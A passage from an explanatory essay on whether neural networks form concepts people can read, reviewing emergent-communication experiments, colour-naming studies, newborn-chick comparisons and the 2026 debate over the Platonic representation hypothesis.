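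The same pattern appears in the agents' internal representations. In the easier game, the similarities between images in the sender's representations correlated at 0.98 with those in the receiver's, but at only 0.33 with those in the input. The sender represented two photographs of avocados very differently, although they looked alike in the input, and represented a telephone and a cabin in a field almost identically.

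This is more striking because the agents saw the photographs through an image network trained on human labels, whose output already groups pictures by category. The agents had something close to human concepts available but didn't use them, because a cruder comparison was enough to win. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) describes the shortcut as a kind of arbitrary hash code that a sender can compute from a picture's low-level features, perhaps even from its pixels.

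Agents can also invent codes with an odd form. In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained agents to communicate about 1,000 items, the most common of which came up 1,000 times as often as the rarest. The agents identified more than 99% of the items correctly, but used their longest messages for the most common ones, often the maximum of 30 symbols.

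Long messages are easier for the receiver to tell apart, and they take the sender no extra effort. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty for length, the agents' code began to follow Zipf's law. The researchers also cite an experiment in which people preferred longer words when length took no extra effort. The backwards code therefore comes from the lack of a penalty for length, and is poor evidence that the agents divide up the world in a strange way.

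### Narrow channels and new learners

According to Bailey and colleagues, a compositional code clearly requires agents to have fewer symbols than meanings, so that they have to combine symbols. The agents with 3 and 12 symbols show that this isn't sufficient. A code is also more likely to be compositional if new learners have to learn it.

In iterated learning, each generation learns a code from the previous generation. A learner sees only some of the messages and has to infer the rest. An arbitrary pairing of message and meaning disappears as soon as one learner misses or forgets it, but a rule can survive because a learner can recover it from a few examples. In the review *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, Simon Kirby writes that the language is likely to become steadily easier to learn. Nicaraguan Sign Language also passed through many groups of new learners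 in its early years.

Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith tried this with people in 2008. They made up random words for 27 pictures of three shapes in three colours moving in three ways. A participant studied about half of the words and then had to name all 27 pictures, including those they had never seen. Their answers became the next participant's study material, and so on through ten people, none of whom was trying to improve the language. In the first experiment, the languages became easier to learn because they lost words, until a handful covered all the pictures. In the second, the researchers removed duplicate words before passing a language on, and the words developed parts, such as a beginning for the colour, a middle for the shape and an ending for the movement.

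These people all spoke a compositional language already, so they may have carried over its habits. Two other experiments make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, systematic structure also developed in behaviour passed along chains of baboons, which have no language. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (2017), Cornish, Dale and colleagues had people memorise and recall sequences that weren't for communicating anything. The sequences still came to resemble language statistically, which the researchers attribute to the way human memory breaks long strings into chunks. A learner with a much larger memory might be under less pressure to develop such structure.

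In experiments with neural networks, researchers imitate new generations by periodically resetting the receiver, so the sender's code has to be easy to learn from scratch. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, combined this with several senders. The agents watched simulated videos of a ball that slid down a ramp and bounced. The balls differed in elasticity, which affects how high they bounce, and in friction, which affects how fast they slide, with five levels of each. The receiver got messages about two videos and had to decide which ball was more elastic and which had more friction.

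Kaszyński measured compositional structure with positional disentanglement. For each position in a message, this takes the information the symbol gives about the property it reveals most, subtracts the information it gives about the runner-up, and divides by the larger amount:

(I₁ − I₂) / I₁

The average over all positions is close to 1 if each position stands for a single property, and close to 0 if every position mixes properties. Kaszyński counted a run as compositional if it scored above 0.4.

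All 80 runs with four agents were compositional, with an average score of 0.999, compared with 43 of 80 runs (54%) with two agents. On combinations of properties that the agents hadn't seen, accuracy was 98.3% in the four-agent runs and 79.3% in the compositional two-agent runs. Doubling the message length in the two-agent system instead reduced the share of compositional runs to 35%. Without the resets, the share was 20%.

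Kaszyński also tested whether a receiver reads the symbols separately. In a new task, a receiver had to compare one ball's elasticity with another ball's friction. Deleting a symbol relevant to the comparison lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while deleting an irrelevant one lowered it by less than 3.

But the four agents are sending modules rather than a community. Each sees two of a video's eight frames, and they all report to the same receiver. The training task also specified elasticity and friction, so the agents learned to express two properties a person had chosen. When the task was to match photographs by category, the agents memorised a code for each category and did little better than chance on new categories (27.5%, against 20% for guessing).

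People can choose the concepts in less obvious ways. In *CTD* (2026), by Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, agents first saw groups of pictures that shared one feature, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and learned a symbol for that feature. They then combined these symbols to describe new pictures, with perfect scores on some sets of images. Although nobody told the agents what "blue" meant, people had chosen to group pictures by colour.

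### Agreement without shared meaning

Agents can also cooperate perfectly while using the same signals in opposite ways. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a sender sees a red or green light, and a receiver in another room can open or close a switch. Agents take turns in each role. They see the signals and rewards but never what happens in the other room, and they don't know which light calls for which action.

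Suppose red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. An agent called Ann sends X for red and Y for green, and her partner Ben learns to open on X and close on Y. When it is Ben's turn to send, he uses Y for red and X for green, so Ann learns to open on Y and close on X. Every exchange succeeds, but if Ann received her own signal for red, she would close the switch.

In all 1,000 runs, pairs of agents learned to coordinate, but in about half of their final exchanges the sender would have responded to its own signal differently than the receiver did. This mismatch became a problem when a third agent joined. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward was 0.80 out of a possible 1.

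Groups that began with three agents, all of whom played with each other, nearly always ended up with shared meanings. This is because Ann has one rule for interpreting signals, so she can understand both Ben and a third agent, Cat, only if Ben and Cat send the same signals. Likewise, Ben can understand both Ann and Cat only if they send the same signals. All three therefore send the same signals, and each would understand its own messages. When two of the three never played together, the misunderstandings came back.

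These agents learn from small tables of past rewards and distinguish only two situations, so the figures may not carry over to neural networks. But the logic does apply to a pair made up of a person and a machine that work out signals together. Their success wouldn't show that they mean the same thing by those signals.

People could avoid this problem by imposing a readable code from the start, but the agents might then perform their task less efficiently. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, Zhang (2026) had two agents meet at a treasure on a 5 by 5 grid. They took 28.7 steps on average with a code they had invented and 43.2 with a simple code Zhang had designed. A probe could recover the sender's situation from the agents' own symbols 58% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhang sees this as a challenge to the idea that thinking requires something like a language.

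The experiment can't support such a strong conclusion. Each agent could see the treasure and its own position, so it could walk there in at most eight steps and wait for the other. Both groups did far worse than agents that never communicated could have done. The gap between the groups probably has more to do with how well the networks had trained than with the drawbacks of a readable code.

### Colour names

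Colour is a good test of concepts because the spectrum has no obvious boundaries, and languages divide it differently. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, used 330 colour chips that speakers of 110 languages had named for the World Color Survey. A sender network saw one chip and sent one of 1,024 words to a receiver network, which then had to pick the sender's chip from a pair. Across runs, the researchers varied how similar the two chips could be.

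They judged each naming system by two quantities. Complexity is the amount of information a word carries about the colour the sender has in mind, written I(M;W). Accuracy is the amount of information a word gives the receiver about the actual colour, written I(U;W). A system with a word for every chip would be very accurate and very complex, and a system with one word for everything would be neither. An efficient system minimises

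I(M;W) − β I(U;W)

where β is the importance given to accuracy. Each value of β has its own best system, and together these form a curve that no naming system can beat.

All 60 successful runs came close to the curve, about as close as human languages do. The agents' naming systems were also simple, as human ones are, with complexity ranging from 0.84 to 2.8 bits. Seven equally common words with sharp boundaries would have a complexity of about 2.8 bits. The agents had enough words to name every chip separately and could have won every round with a more complex system, but their best systems won between 95% and 99% of rounds. When the researchers let the agents send more continuous signals instead of distinct words, the systems became more complex and eventually inefficient. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming is a general property of communicating in discrete symbols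 and doesn't depend on human biology. In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) had also found near-optimal colour naming in agents trained by a different method.

*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) shows that many highly efficient ways of dividing up colors don't look much like human ones, and notes that the 2021 agents' systems also differed from the human pattern. Agents came closer to that pattern when they both communicated and passed their words on to new learners. Either process alone had a less clear effect. Efficiency therefore limits which concepts agents might form, but not to human ones alone, and learning from a previous generation narrows the range further.

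The agents' input also reflected human biology. They received each colour as three numbers in a space designed to match human vision, in which colours that look similar to people are close together. For an agent with a different sense of colour, different colours would have been similar. Because these agents started from human similarities, even their unfamiliar categories should be teachable. A person could learn one by looking at the chips it covers, much as people learn the colour words of a foreign language.

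### Translating an invented code into English

Most attempts to read these codes start from a list of attributes or from pairs of messages and human descriptions. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, worked without such pairs. In their game, one agent described an everyday photograph in six symbols, each chosen from 64, and another had to pick it out from ten photographs. The agents succeeded between 70.5% and 80.2% of the time, depending on how the other nine photographs were chosen.

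The researchers then took a translation system that had already learned English and trained it on two separate collections, the agents' messages and English captions, without showing it which caption belonged with which message. The system learned to represent both collections in a common space, then practised by translating messages into English and back and correcting differences from the original.

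Two scores measure how well this worked. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with human captions, on a scale from 0 to 100. CLIP, a model that connects text and pictures, scores how well a translation fits the original photograph.

| Text | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Translations of trained agents' messages | 6.08 to 9.21 | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| Translations of untrained agents' messages | 0.07 | 0.15 |
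| Translations of Chinese captions | 5.65 | Not reported |
| Human captions | – | 0.29 |

The BLEU scores look impressive next to the result for Chinese, but there were far fewer Chinese captions to learn from. Many captions also use the same phrases, so a translator can gain some BLEU points by writing a typical caption. CLIP is a better test because it checks the text against the picture. The best translations had CLIP scores a little under a third of the way from those of untrained agents to those of human captions. These translations often got the main subject right but the details wrong, and one added a computer mouse that wasn't in the picture.

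The English captions came from the same collection of photographs that the agents saw, so the translator had advance information about the likely subjects of the messages, which someone facing a foreign code might not have. The agents' image network was also first trained on human labels. Each run produced its own code, and there was no correlation between how well the system translated particular messages from one run and from another. Learning to read one pair of agents would therefore help little with reading the next.

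The type of game also affected the scores, which were highest when the other photographs came from a range of categories and lowest when the photographs showed related things, such as a giraffe and a cow. When all ten showed the same kind of thing, the agents used the fewest symbols, and Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents were signalling features such as camera angle, background or object size. People have concepts for all of these, but captions rarely mention them, so a translator trained on captions would tend to miss them.

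### Readable codes and readable concepts

A code can be hard to read even when the concepts behind it are familiar, as homesign was for the mothers of homesigners. A code can also be readable because people supplied its concepts, and human concepts enter the main experiments at different points.

| Experiment | What the agents receive | Where human concepts come in |
|---|---|---|
| Kottur and colleagues | Lists of attributes | The attributes and the questions |
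| Bouchacourt and Baroni | Photographs, through a network trained on human labels | The image network |
| Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019 | 1,000 items with no features | Nowhere, but the items have nothing in common to form concepts about |
| Chaabouni and colleagues, 2021 | Colours as three numbers | The numbers, which follow human vision |
| Levy and colleagues | Photographs, through a network first trained on human labels | The image network and the translator's captions |
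| Kaszyński | Video, through networks trained without labels | The properties the agents have to compare |
| Carmeli and colleagues | Attribute lists or pictures | The choice of what the targets share |

*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that most experiments with pictures use a fixed, pretrained image network. The results therefore show how a code relates to features the agents were given, but reveal little about which features agents would learn on their own. An image network trained on labels doesn't guarantee human concepts, as the success on noise shows. But if agents with such a network develop a symbol for dogs, the labels are the most likely source.

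The tools for reading codes have their own bias. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes a program that searches for patterns in messages. It collects all the messages about pictures with a certain attribute, such as a circle, and looks for positions where the symbol never changes. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same for all pictures. This saves a lot of manual work, but people still have to list the attributes, so the program has the same limitation as a probe.

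Topographic similarity depends on such a list too, which can make an orderly code look like a mess. Take the nine coloured shapes again, and suppose the agents group them like this:

| Symbol | In first place | In second place |
|---|---|---|
| a | Red circle, blue square, green triangle | Red circle, green square, blue triangle |
| b | Green circle, red square, blue triangle | Green circle, blue square, red triangle |
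| c | Blue circle, green square, red triangle | Blue circle, red square, green triangle |

Every object still has its own message, such as "aa" for a red circle and "ca" for a green square. But any two objects with the same colour or the same shape now have messages that differ in both symbols, while objects that differ in both colour and shape have messages that share one. The topographic similarity is −1, which is the worst possible score and lower than the arbitrary code's. If researchers described the objects by the two groupings in the table instead of by colour and shape, the same code would score a perfect 1.

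This is Goodman's puzzle about grue in another form. The code is compositional, but it is built from concepts nobody uses. A person could still learn all six groups in a few minutes, but standard tests would score the code as unstructured. Some codes that researchers have dismissed as arbitrary could be of this kind, although agents that do badly on new combinations, as Kottur's first ones did, probably don't have an orderly code of any sort.

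Among these experiments, the agents that succeeded on noise are the best candidates for having alien concepts. They had some way of comparing two images that worked on noise as well as pictures of beavers and bayonets. Bouchacourt and Baroni call the properties involved "inscrutable", but they didn't test whether a person could learn the comparison from examples.

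## How much do the human cases tell us about machines?

Homesigners and artificial agents differ in much more than their brains, so the human brain may not explain why homesigners' signals are often readable and agents' codes often aren't.

| Learner | Brain | Body | World | Family life and gestures | Community | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigning child | Human | Human, without hearing | Physical | Yes | Usually no other signers | None accessible |
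| First deaf pupils in Managua | Human | Human, without hearing | Physical | Yes | Other deaf children | None accessible at first |
| Signalling agents | Small network | None | Lists, pictures or short videos | No | One or more other agents | Only the code they invent |
| Self-play game system | Large network | None | A board and rules | No | Copies of itself | None |
| Chick raised alone by researchers | Bird | Bird | A bare room with one object on a screen | No | None | None |
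| Network trained on a chick's view | Network | Simulated camera | A simulation of that room | No | None | None |

The homesigners' successes show that a child can distinguish the one who acts from the thing acted on without learning the distinction from a language. They can't show whether the distinction came from the brain or from the world, because the child has a human brain and also experiences the world. Pictures of the same kind of thing produce similar activity in the visual cortex of two-month-old babies, according to *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*. Babies that age are far too young to know words for the categories, but they also have human brains, so this finding leaves the same question open.

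We can learn more about machines from the homesigners' failures. The Nicaraguan adults who had no general method of counting are counterexamples to the claim that every capable learner will learn to count just from experience of the world. But a machine wouldn't necessarily fail too, since it might practise on millions of examples.

The signalling agents lack both a human brain and a rich world, and either lack could explain an odd code. To find out which one is responsible, researchers need to put different brains in the same world.

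### Chicks and networks in the same room

Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and their colleagues at Indiana University do this with newborn chicks. A chick can walk on its first day and doesn't need its mother to survive. It also imprints, which means it becomes attached to an object it sees early in life and tries to stay close to it. The researchers hatch each chick in darkness and raise it alone in a white chamber where the only object is on a screen. Later they show that object and a new one on opposite walls and measure where the chick spends its time.

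*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses results from 35 chicks. Each chick spent a week with an object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees, and could then recognise it from 11 new ranges of angles. The researchers copied the chicks' chamber in a video game engine, recorded what a chick moving around it might see, and trained networks on the unlabelled images. Networks trained with five different methods told the experiment's two objects apart 68.5% to 82.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

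Some of this success came from the networks' design. They were convolutional, which means they look for the same small patterns all over an image, much as AlphaZero's network does on a board. Before any training, a 10-layer version scored 60.1% and a 34-layer version scored 76.1%. Learning also mattered, since the best 10-layer network reached 88.9% after training. Transformers, the more general design behind language models, also learned the task and did about as well as the chicks or better.

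The viewing angles that were hard for the chicks were also hard for most networks that had learned from the order of the images. This is some evidence against alien concepts, because a network that relied on a feature no chick uses would probably fail at different angles. But there were only 12 ranges of angles, and some may be hard for any learner because the object looks so different when seen from them. The networks' scores also came from a probe trained on labelled pictures of both objects, and the chicks never had such pictures. In a version without labels, the convolutional network and three of four transformers still distinguished the familiar object from the new one.

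Chicks and networks can also fail in the same ways. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* reports the same learning patterns in transformers that learned from the order of images.

### Shape, colour and the eye

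Chicks raised with a single object also learn to sort things by shape. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) tested whether transformers would do the same, using 16 objects in four shapes and four colours. Untrained transformers represented objects of the same colour similarly. After training on 80,000 images from the simulated chamber, all but the smallest grouped the objects by shape. The transformers didn't learn to group by shape if the researchers shuffled the images, and mostly failed if the simulated chick couldn't turn its head or walk smoothly from place to place.

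The chamber was only part of the cause. The researchers had also altered the training images in several ways, as is common in computer vision. When they tested each alteration separately, on video from cameras worn by people, only turning images grey or changing their colours at random led the transformers to group by shape. Both make colour less reliable, so by using them the researchers had steered the networks towards shape.

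Pandey and colleagues then replaced the alterations with a simple artificial retina that, like a human eye, sees colour mainly in a small central area. Transformers with this retina grouped objects by shape, but those with a larger colour area grouped them by colour. With a more realistic retina, transformers with the larger area also grouped objects by shape. So changing only the retina could lead the same design, trained on the same video, to rely on a different concept. This supports the view that a learner's senses shape its concepts, at least for small networks. Wentworth would expect such differences to fade in more capable ones. People have concepts of both shape and colour, so they could read either one.

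Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. In the group's newest study, *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of these waves. Although the images contained no objects, the transformers' early layers became sensitive to the angle of edges and their later layers to shape. Later layers also drew on larger areas of the image. Newborn visual systems have all three features, and none appeared in the transformers when the researchers scrambled the order of the images.

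Pandey and colleagues conclude that brains and transformers learn in common ways, and they present this as evidence against the idea that engineers have built an "alien" intelligence. Three broad features of early vision are weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers also argue that genes need not be central to organising the visual system. But the waves come from the animal's own biology, so evolution may have supplied the training data even if it didn't supply the result. A self-play system gets no such data. In a conference abstract, Samantha Wood (2026) gives biology a larger role, attributing the development of perception to general-purpose networks together with "domain-optimized bodies".

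### What chicks do and networks don't

The same group also found a task that chicks solve and networks fail. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024), chicks spent five days with one object rotating in front of one background. They had never seen the object and background separately, but they recognised the object on new backgrounds.

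The artificial agents controlled a simulated chick and earned more reward when the object filled more of their view. Nearly all learned to approach it, but none learned to recognise it independently of the background. Larger vision networks, memory, a motion-sensitive eye and ten times as much training didn't help. Vision networks pretrained on large collections of images didn't help either, even though parts of some of them separated the object from the background. Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents had the right features but didn't discover which ones to use. If so, the concept could be decoded from the network, but the agent didn't act on it. The researchers tried only a limited range of designs, so another might succeed.

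*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence for something inborn. Four chicks grew up in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind another. They saw this thousands of times and never saw an object behave normally. When tested, all four still spent more time by the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world. A network trained only to predict what came next could probably have learned the unnatural rule, because it had no exceptions.

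Wood and colleagues describe the chicks' expectation as an inductive bias, perhaps formed by retinal waves before hatching and then fixed. Steven Byrnes, in the forum post *Wood's new preprint on object permanence*, suggests that an inborn brainstem mechanism may instead keep track of where something worth approaching was last seen. In that case the chick might behave correctly without having learned a concept of a lasting object.

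Four chicks per group is a small sample, though all eight behaved the same way. Experience does matter in other cases, since chicks raised with objects that visibly jump about become worse at finding hidden ones. Many inborn tendencies may also be much weaker than this one. *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals*, from Queen Mary University of London, describes newborn animals as combining many weak, short-lived biases about such things as sound, movement and colour.

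### People and networks learning the same languages

Chicks can't show whether a human brain matters for language. In *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?*, Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) compared people and networks by teaching both the same ten artificial languages. Groups of people had invented these languages in an earlier experiment to describe four unfamiliar shapes moving in different directions. Some languages had almost no structure, with unrelated words such as "kuim" and "goom" for the same shape moving in two directions. Others reused parts of words, as in "fest-ii" and "fest-ui". Their topographic similarity ranged from 0.09 to 0.85.

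Ten people and 100 newly created networks learned each language from 23 examples, making 100 people and 1,000 networks in all. The researchers also gave the examples to GPT-3.5, a language model that had already learned from human text. Every learner then had to name scenes it hadn't seen.

People and networks both produced more systematic new names when the language was more structured, and the networks' names were also closer to each other's and to people's. For one scene in a language with little structure, a person produced "kokoke", a network "seefe" and GPT-3.5 "tik-tik". For a scene in a much more structured language, all three produced "fas-a".

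Limited memory can't fully explain this shared advantage. On words they had already studied, people made errors 33.3% of the time, the networks 13.9% and GPT-3.5 7.4%. As the networks trained for longer, structure mattered less for how well they reproduced studied words and more for how systematically they named new scenes. So a learner with plenty of memory can still benefit from reusable parts.

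But the networks didn't have to discover shape or direction. They received each scene as six numbers, four for the shape and two for the angle, so shape 2 moving at 90 degrees was (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0), whereas people watched videos. The experiment shows that networks can make good use of human concepts once they have them, but it gives little evidence about which concepts they would form from the videos. Learning a structured language is also easier than inventing one. Galke and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents with more compositional codes were no better at generalising, and they suspect that those agents were under no pressure to make their codes learnable.

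### Shared pressures and inherited biases

Someone who expects machines to form readable concepts can argue that children and machines face similar pressures. Both have limited capacity, though a network's limit is much higher. Both learn recurring parts better because those parts appear more often. Passing a code on to new learners also favours rules, whether the learners are children or freshly reset networks. In chess, the same pawn formations recur in millions of games, so a network might benefit from representing them once and reusing the result.

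The best reply is that these pressures favour reusable parts without determining what the parts are, as with the odd groupings of coloured shapes. Evolution has had a very long time to adapt animals to a world where objects move continuously, and it may have prepared children to notice who is acting on what. A machine trained from scratch has no such history, even under strong pressure to be systematic.

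Engineers can supply some of what evolution gave animals. In the shape experiments, convolutional networks learned to group by shape in nearly all the restricted conditions where most transformers failed, because their design already reflects how images are laid out. Machines can therefore have useful biases, but these come from people or from whatever design happens to train well. The chick studies suggest that ordinary training can produce a preference for shape, given the right images and the right kind of eye, while separating an object from its background may require more than that. It is unclear how far either finding applies to a board game, where the pieces arrive already separated.

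### Predictions for self-play systems

Suppose researchers train several networks by self-play on the same game, with different designs and random starting points, until they are equally strong. If the task determines the concepts, a concept that one network uses should usually appear in the others, and agreement should increase as the networks get stronger. The shared concepts should include the human concepts that help predict who will win. This view would be hard to defend if equally strong networks relied on different concepts, or if probes for human concepts did no better on trained networks than on untrained ones.

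If inherited biases matter most, an agent's concepts should depend on its design. A network that treats the board as a grid should use different concepts from one that doesn't, even if both play equally well. Neither should have the concepts that people get from human perception. The view would be wrong if very different designs kept forming the same concepts, including the ones people get from perception.

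Neither prediction covers whether people could learn the unfamiliar concepts that remain, but the argument from shared pressures implies one that does. Researchers could regularly replace the network with a new one that has to learn from a small sample of its predecessor's games. Concepts from this line of networks should be easier to teach to people than concepts from an equally strong network that never had to pass anything on. If players learned both equally well, the pressure to be learnable would not be making concepts easier for people to learn, contrary to what the argument's defenders claim.

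Counting allows a sharper test. Suppose two copies of a system are trained on a game in which they have to match sets of up to 20 stones without pairing them off. If Minsky was right that a search through simple processes soon finds counting, the system should also succeed with 40 stones. If learners rarely invent counting without a shared language, the system should do well up to 20 stones and make mistakes above that.

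## Do neural networks converge when people do not supply the data?

Researchers compare the representations of separately trained networks, but seldom those of networks that play games. Most of the networks in these comparisons learned from photographs and text. They are becoming more alike in some respects, but researchers dispute how far this goes, and the similarity may come from the data. Fewer networks learned from measurements, simulated movement or the output of computer programs, but these provide a better test.

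### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of one world, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the world behind them. The idea is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it concerns existing networks.

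Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world made up of separate events. Some networks learn by telling pairs of things that occur close together from pairs that don't. With enough data, such a network's measure of how similar a and b are approaches, up to a constant,

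log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

This compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose lightning strikes in 1% of minutes, heavy rain falls in 5%, and both happen in 0.5%. By chance, both would happen in 0.05%, so the ratio is 10. One network gets camera images of flashes and wet streets, and another gets recordings of thunder and drumming rain. The ratio is 10 for both, so they arrive at the same similarities.

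The proof requires each sensor to give a different reading for each event. A microphone can't distinguish fog from clear air, so a network trained only on sound would not learn what fog occurs with. Huh and colleagues accept this limit and expect two networks to agree only to the extent that their inputs carry the same information.

### Do two networks pick the same neighbours?

A network represents each item as a list of numbers, but the tenth number in one network's list doesn't correspond to the tenth in another's. Huh and colleagues therefore find each item's neighbours, the items a network represents most similarly to it, and count how many neighbours the two networks have in common.

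Suppose one network sees photographs of five things and another reads captions for the same photographs. The table shows which item each network places closest.

| Item | Closest in the picture network | Closest in the text network | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Eagle | Eagle | Yes |
| Eagle | Glider | Sparrow | No |
| Glider | Eagle | Van | No |
| Van | Bus | Bus | Yes |
| Bus | Van | Van | Yes |

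Three of the five match, so the score is 0.6, compared with 0.25 for choosing neighbours at random. The picture network puts the eagle next to the glider because they have similar outlines, while the text network puts the glider with the vehicles.

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to image networks and the pictures' captions to language models. They scored each pair of networks by the average share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that were the same in both. Better language models had higher scores with image networks, but the highest was only 0.16, where chance gives about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement. They also compared 78 image networks with each other, and those that could solve more tasks were more alike.

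Even a perfect score would not show what two networks have in common. If every bird in the collection appears against the sky, one network could group the pictures by bird and the other by sky, and each picture would still have the same neighbours in both. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection in philosophical terms, arguing that similarity scores of this kind cannot determine which of several things a representation is about.

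### The dispute of 2026

The neighbour score is a local measure because it uses only the closest items. Global measures, of which the most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher on such measures even if they have nothing in common. When a network uses many numbers per item and there are few items, unrelated representations look somewhat alike by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck.

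To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they find the level τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 looks high, but if τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is only 0.2.

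They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of picture and language networks. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the overall layout.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned the local agreement too. With only 1,024 items, two networks may place an item nearest the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In the example above, both put the van next to the bus. If we added a lorry photographed from the same side as the van, and a second van photographed from the front, the picture network would probably put the first van closest to the lorry, and the text network would put it closest to the second van. Both would still place it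 among vehicles, but its nearest neighbour would differ.

Koepke and colleagues found this effect at a large scale. When they compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, agreement between a picture network and a language model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. Two picture networks, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Agreement between pictures and text stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours. The two kinds of network therefore agree on broad categories, which Koepke and colleagues say is "expected from overlapping internet data", but organise the items within a category differently. Longer captions increased agreement up to about 100 to 250 words and made little difference after that.

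In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had confused the difference between local and global measures with the difference between links and distances. Their local measure compared which items are linked, while their global ones also depended on how far apart the items are. You and colleagues built a global measure that uses only links, based on the shortest set of links that connects every item. By this measure, networks still converged after calibration. Agreement was much weaker, both locally and globally, when the distances also had to match.

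A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, challenged parts of all three studies. They found that about 88% of the links shared in You and colleagues' measure joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeats the local score. They also showed that calibration can remove a global trend. The chance level of CKA is higher for layers that spread their activity over more dimensions, and when researchers take the best match over all layers, the correction can grow faster with network size than the score does. In the LLaMA family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration. When the layers were chosen in advance, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families tested. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The LLaMA result comes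 from only three model sizes, so it shows that calibration can reverse a trend, but not what the true trend is.

Shi and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues both describe larger samples as a more demanding test, so they disagree less than it may seem. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in agreement to this stricter test, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a large collection than in a small one. In their experiment, agreement between pictures and text fell from 0.091 on 256 items to 0.0085 on 16,384. But copies of one language model that had started from different random settings agreed almost equally well at every sample size, so networks with the same design and the same kind of data can agree on fine detail.

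Most of the evidence for convergence is therefore about broad groupings, such as birds with birds and vehicles with vehicles. If networks converge only on these groupings, a person could expect to recognise a network's main categories but not the finer distinctions inside them.

### Pictures and text that people made

A more basic problem with applying this dispute to a learner without human data is that people made nearly everything these networks learned from. For example, someone chose to photograph an eagle, centred it in the frame and captioned the bird rather than the cloud behind it. Two networks could both form the category "eagle" because they learned from these choices, even if the structure of the world alone wouldn't lead them to it.

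A colour experiment by Huh and colleagues shows how hard it is to exclude human influence. They counted which colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs and arranged the colours accordingly, without using any words. The result roughly matched both human colour perception and an arrangement derived from language models. This is some evidence that the concept of similar colours doesn't depend on language. But cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, so human biology had already shaped the pixels.

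Many of the 78 vision networks learned from synthetic images instead of photographs. They could help separate the influence of the world from the influence of photographers' choices, but the published comparison sorts networks by how many tasks they solve, so it doesn't show whether the ones trained on synthetic images converged with the rest.

The amount of human data also seems to affect agreement. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, agree more about common English words than about rare ones. They attribute this to noise, since a network with few examples of a word can't represent it precisely. They also used sparse autoencoders to split each network's activity into features, which often matched better between picture and language networks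 than the original activity did. They infer that networks share a stock of attributes but weight and arrange them differently. If rarity has a similar effect in self-play, a network and a person might agree most about situations that both meet often, and least about positions that only the network reaches.

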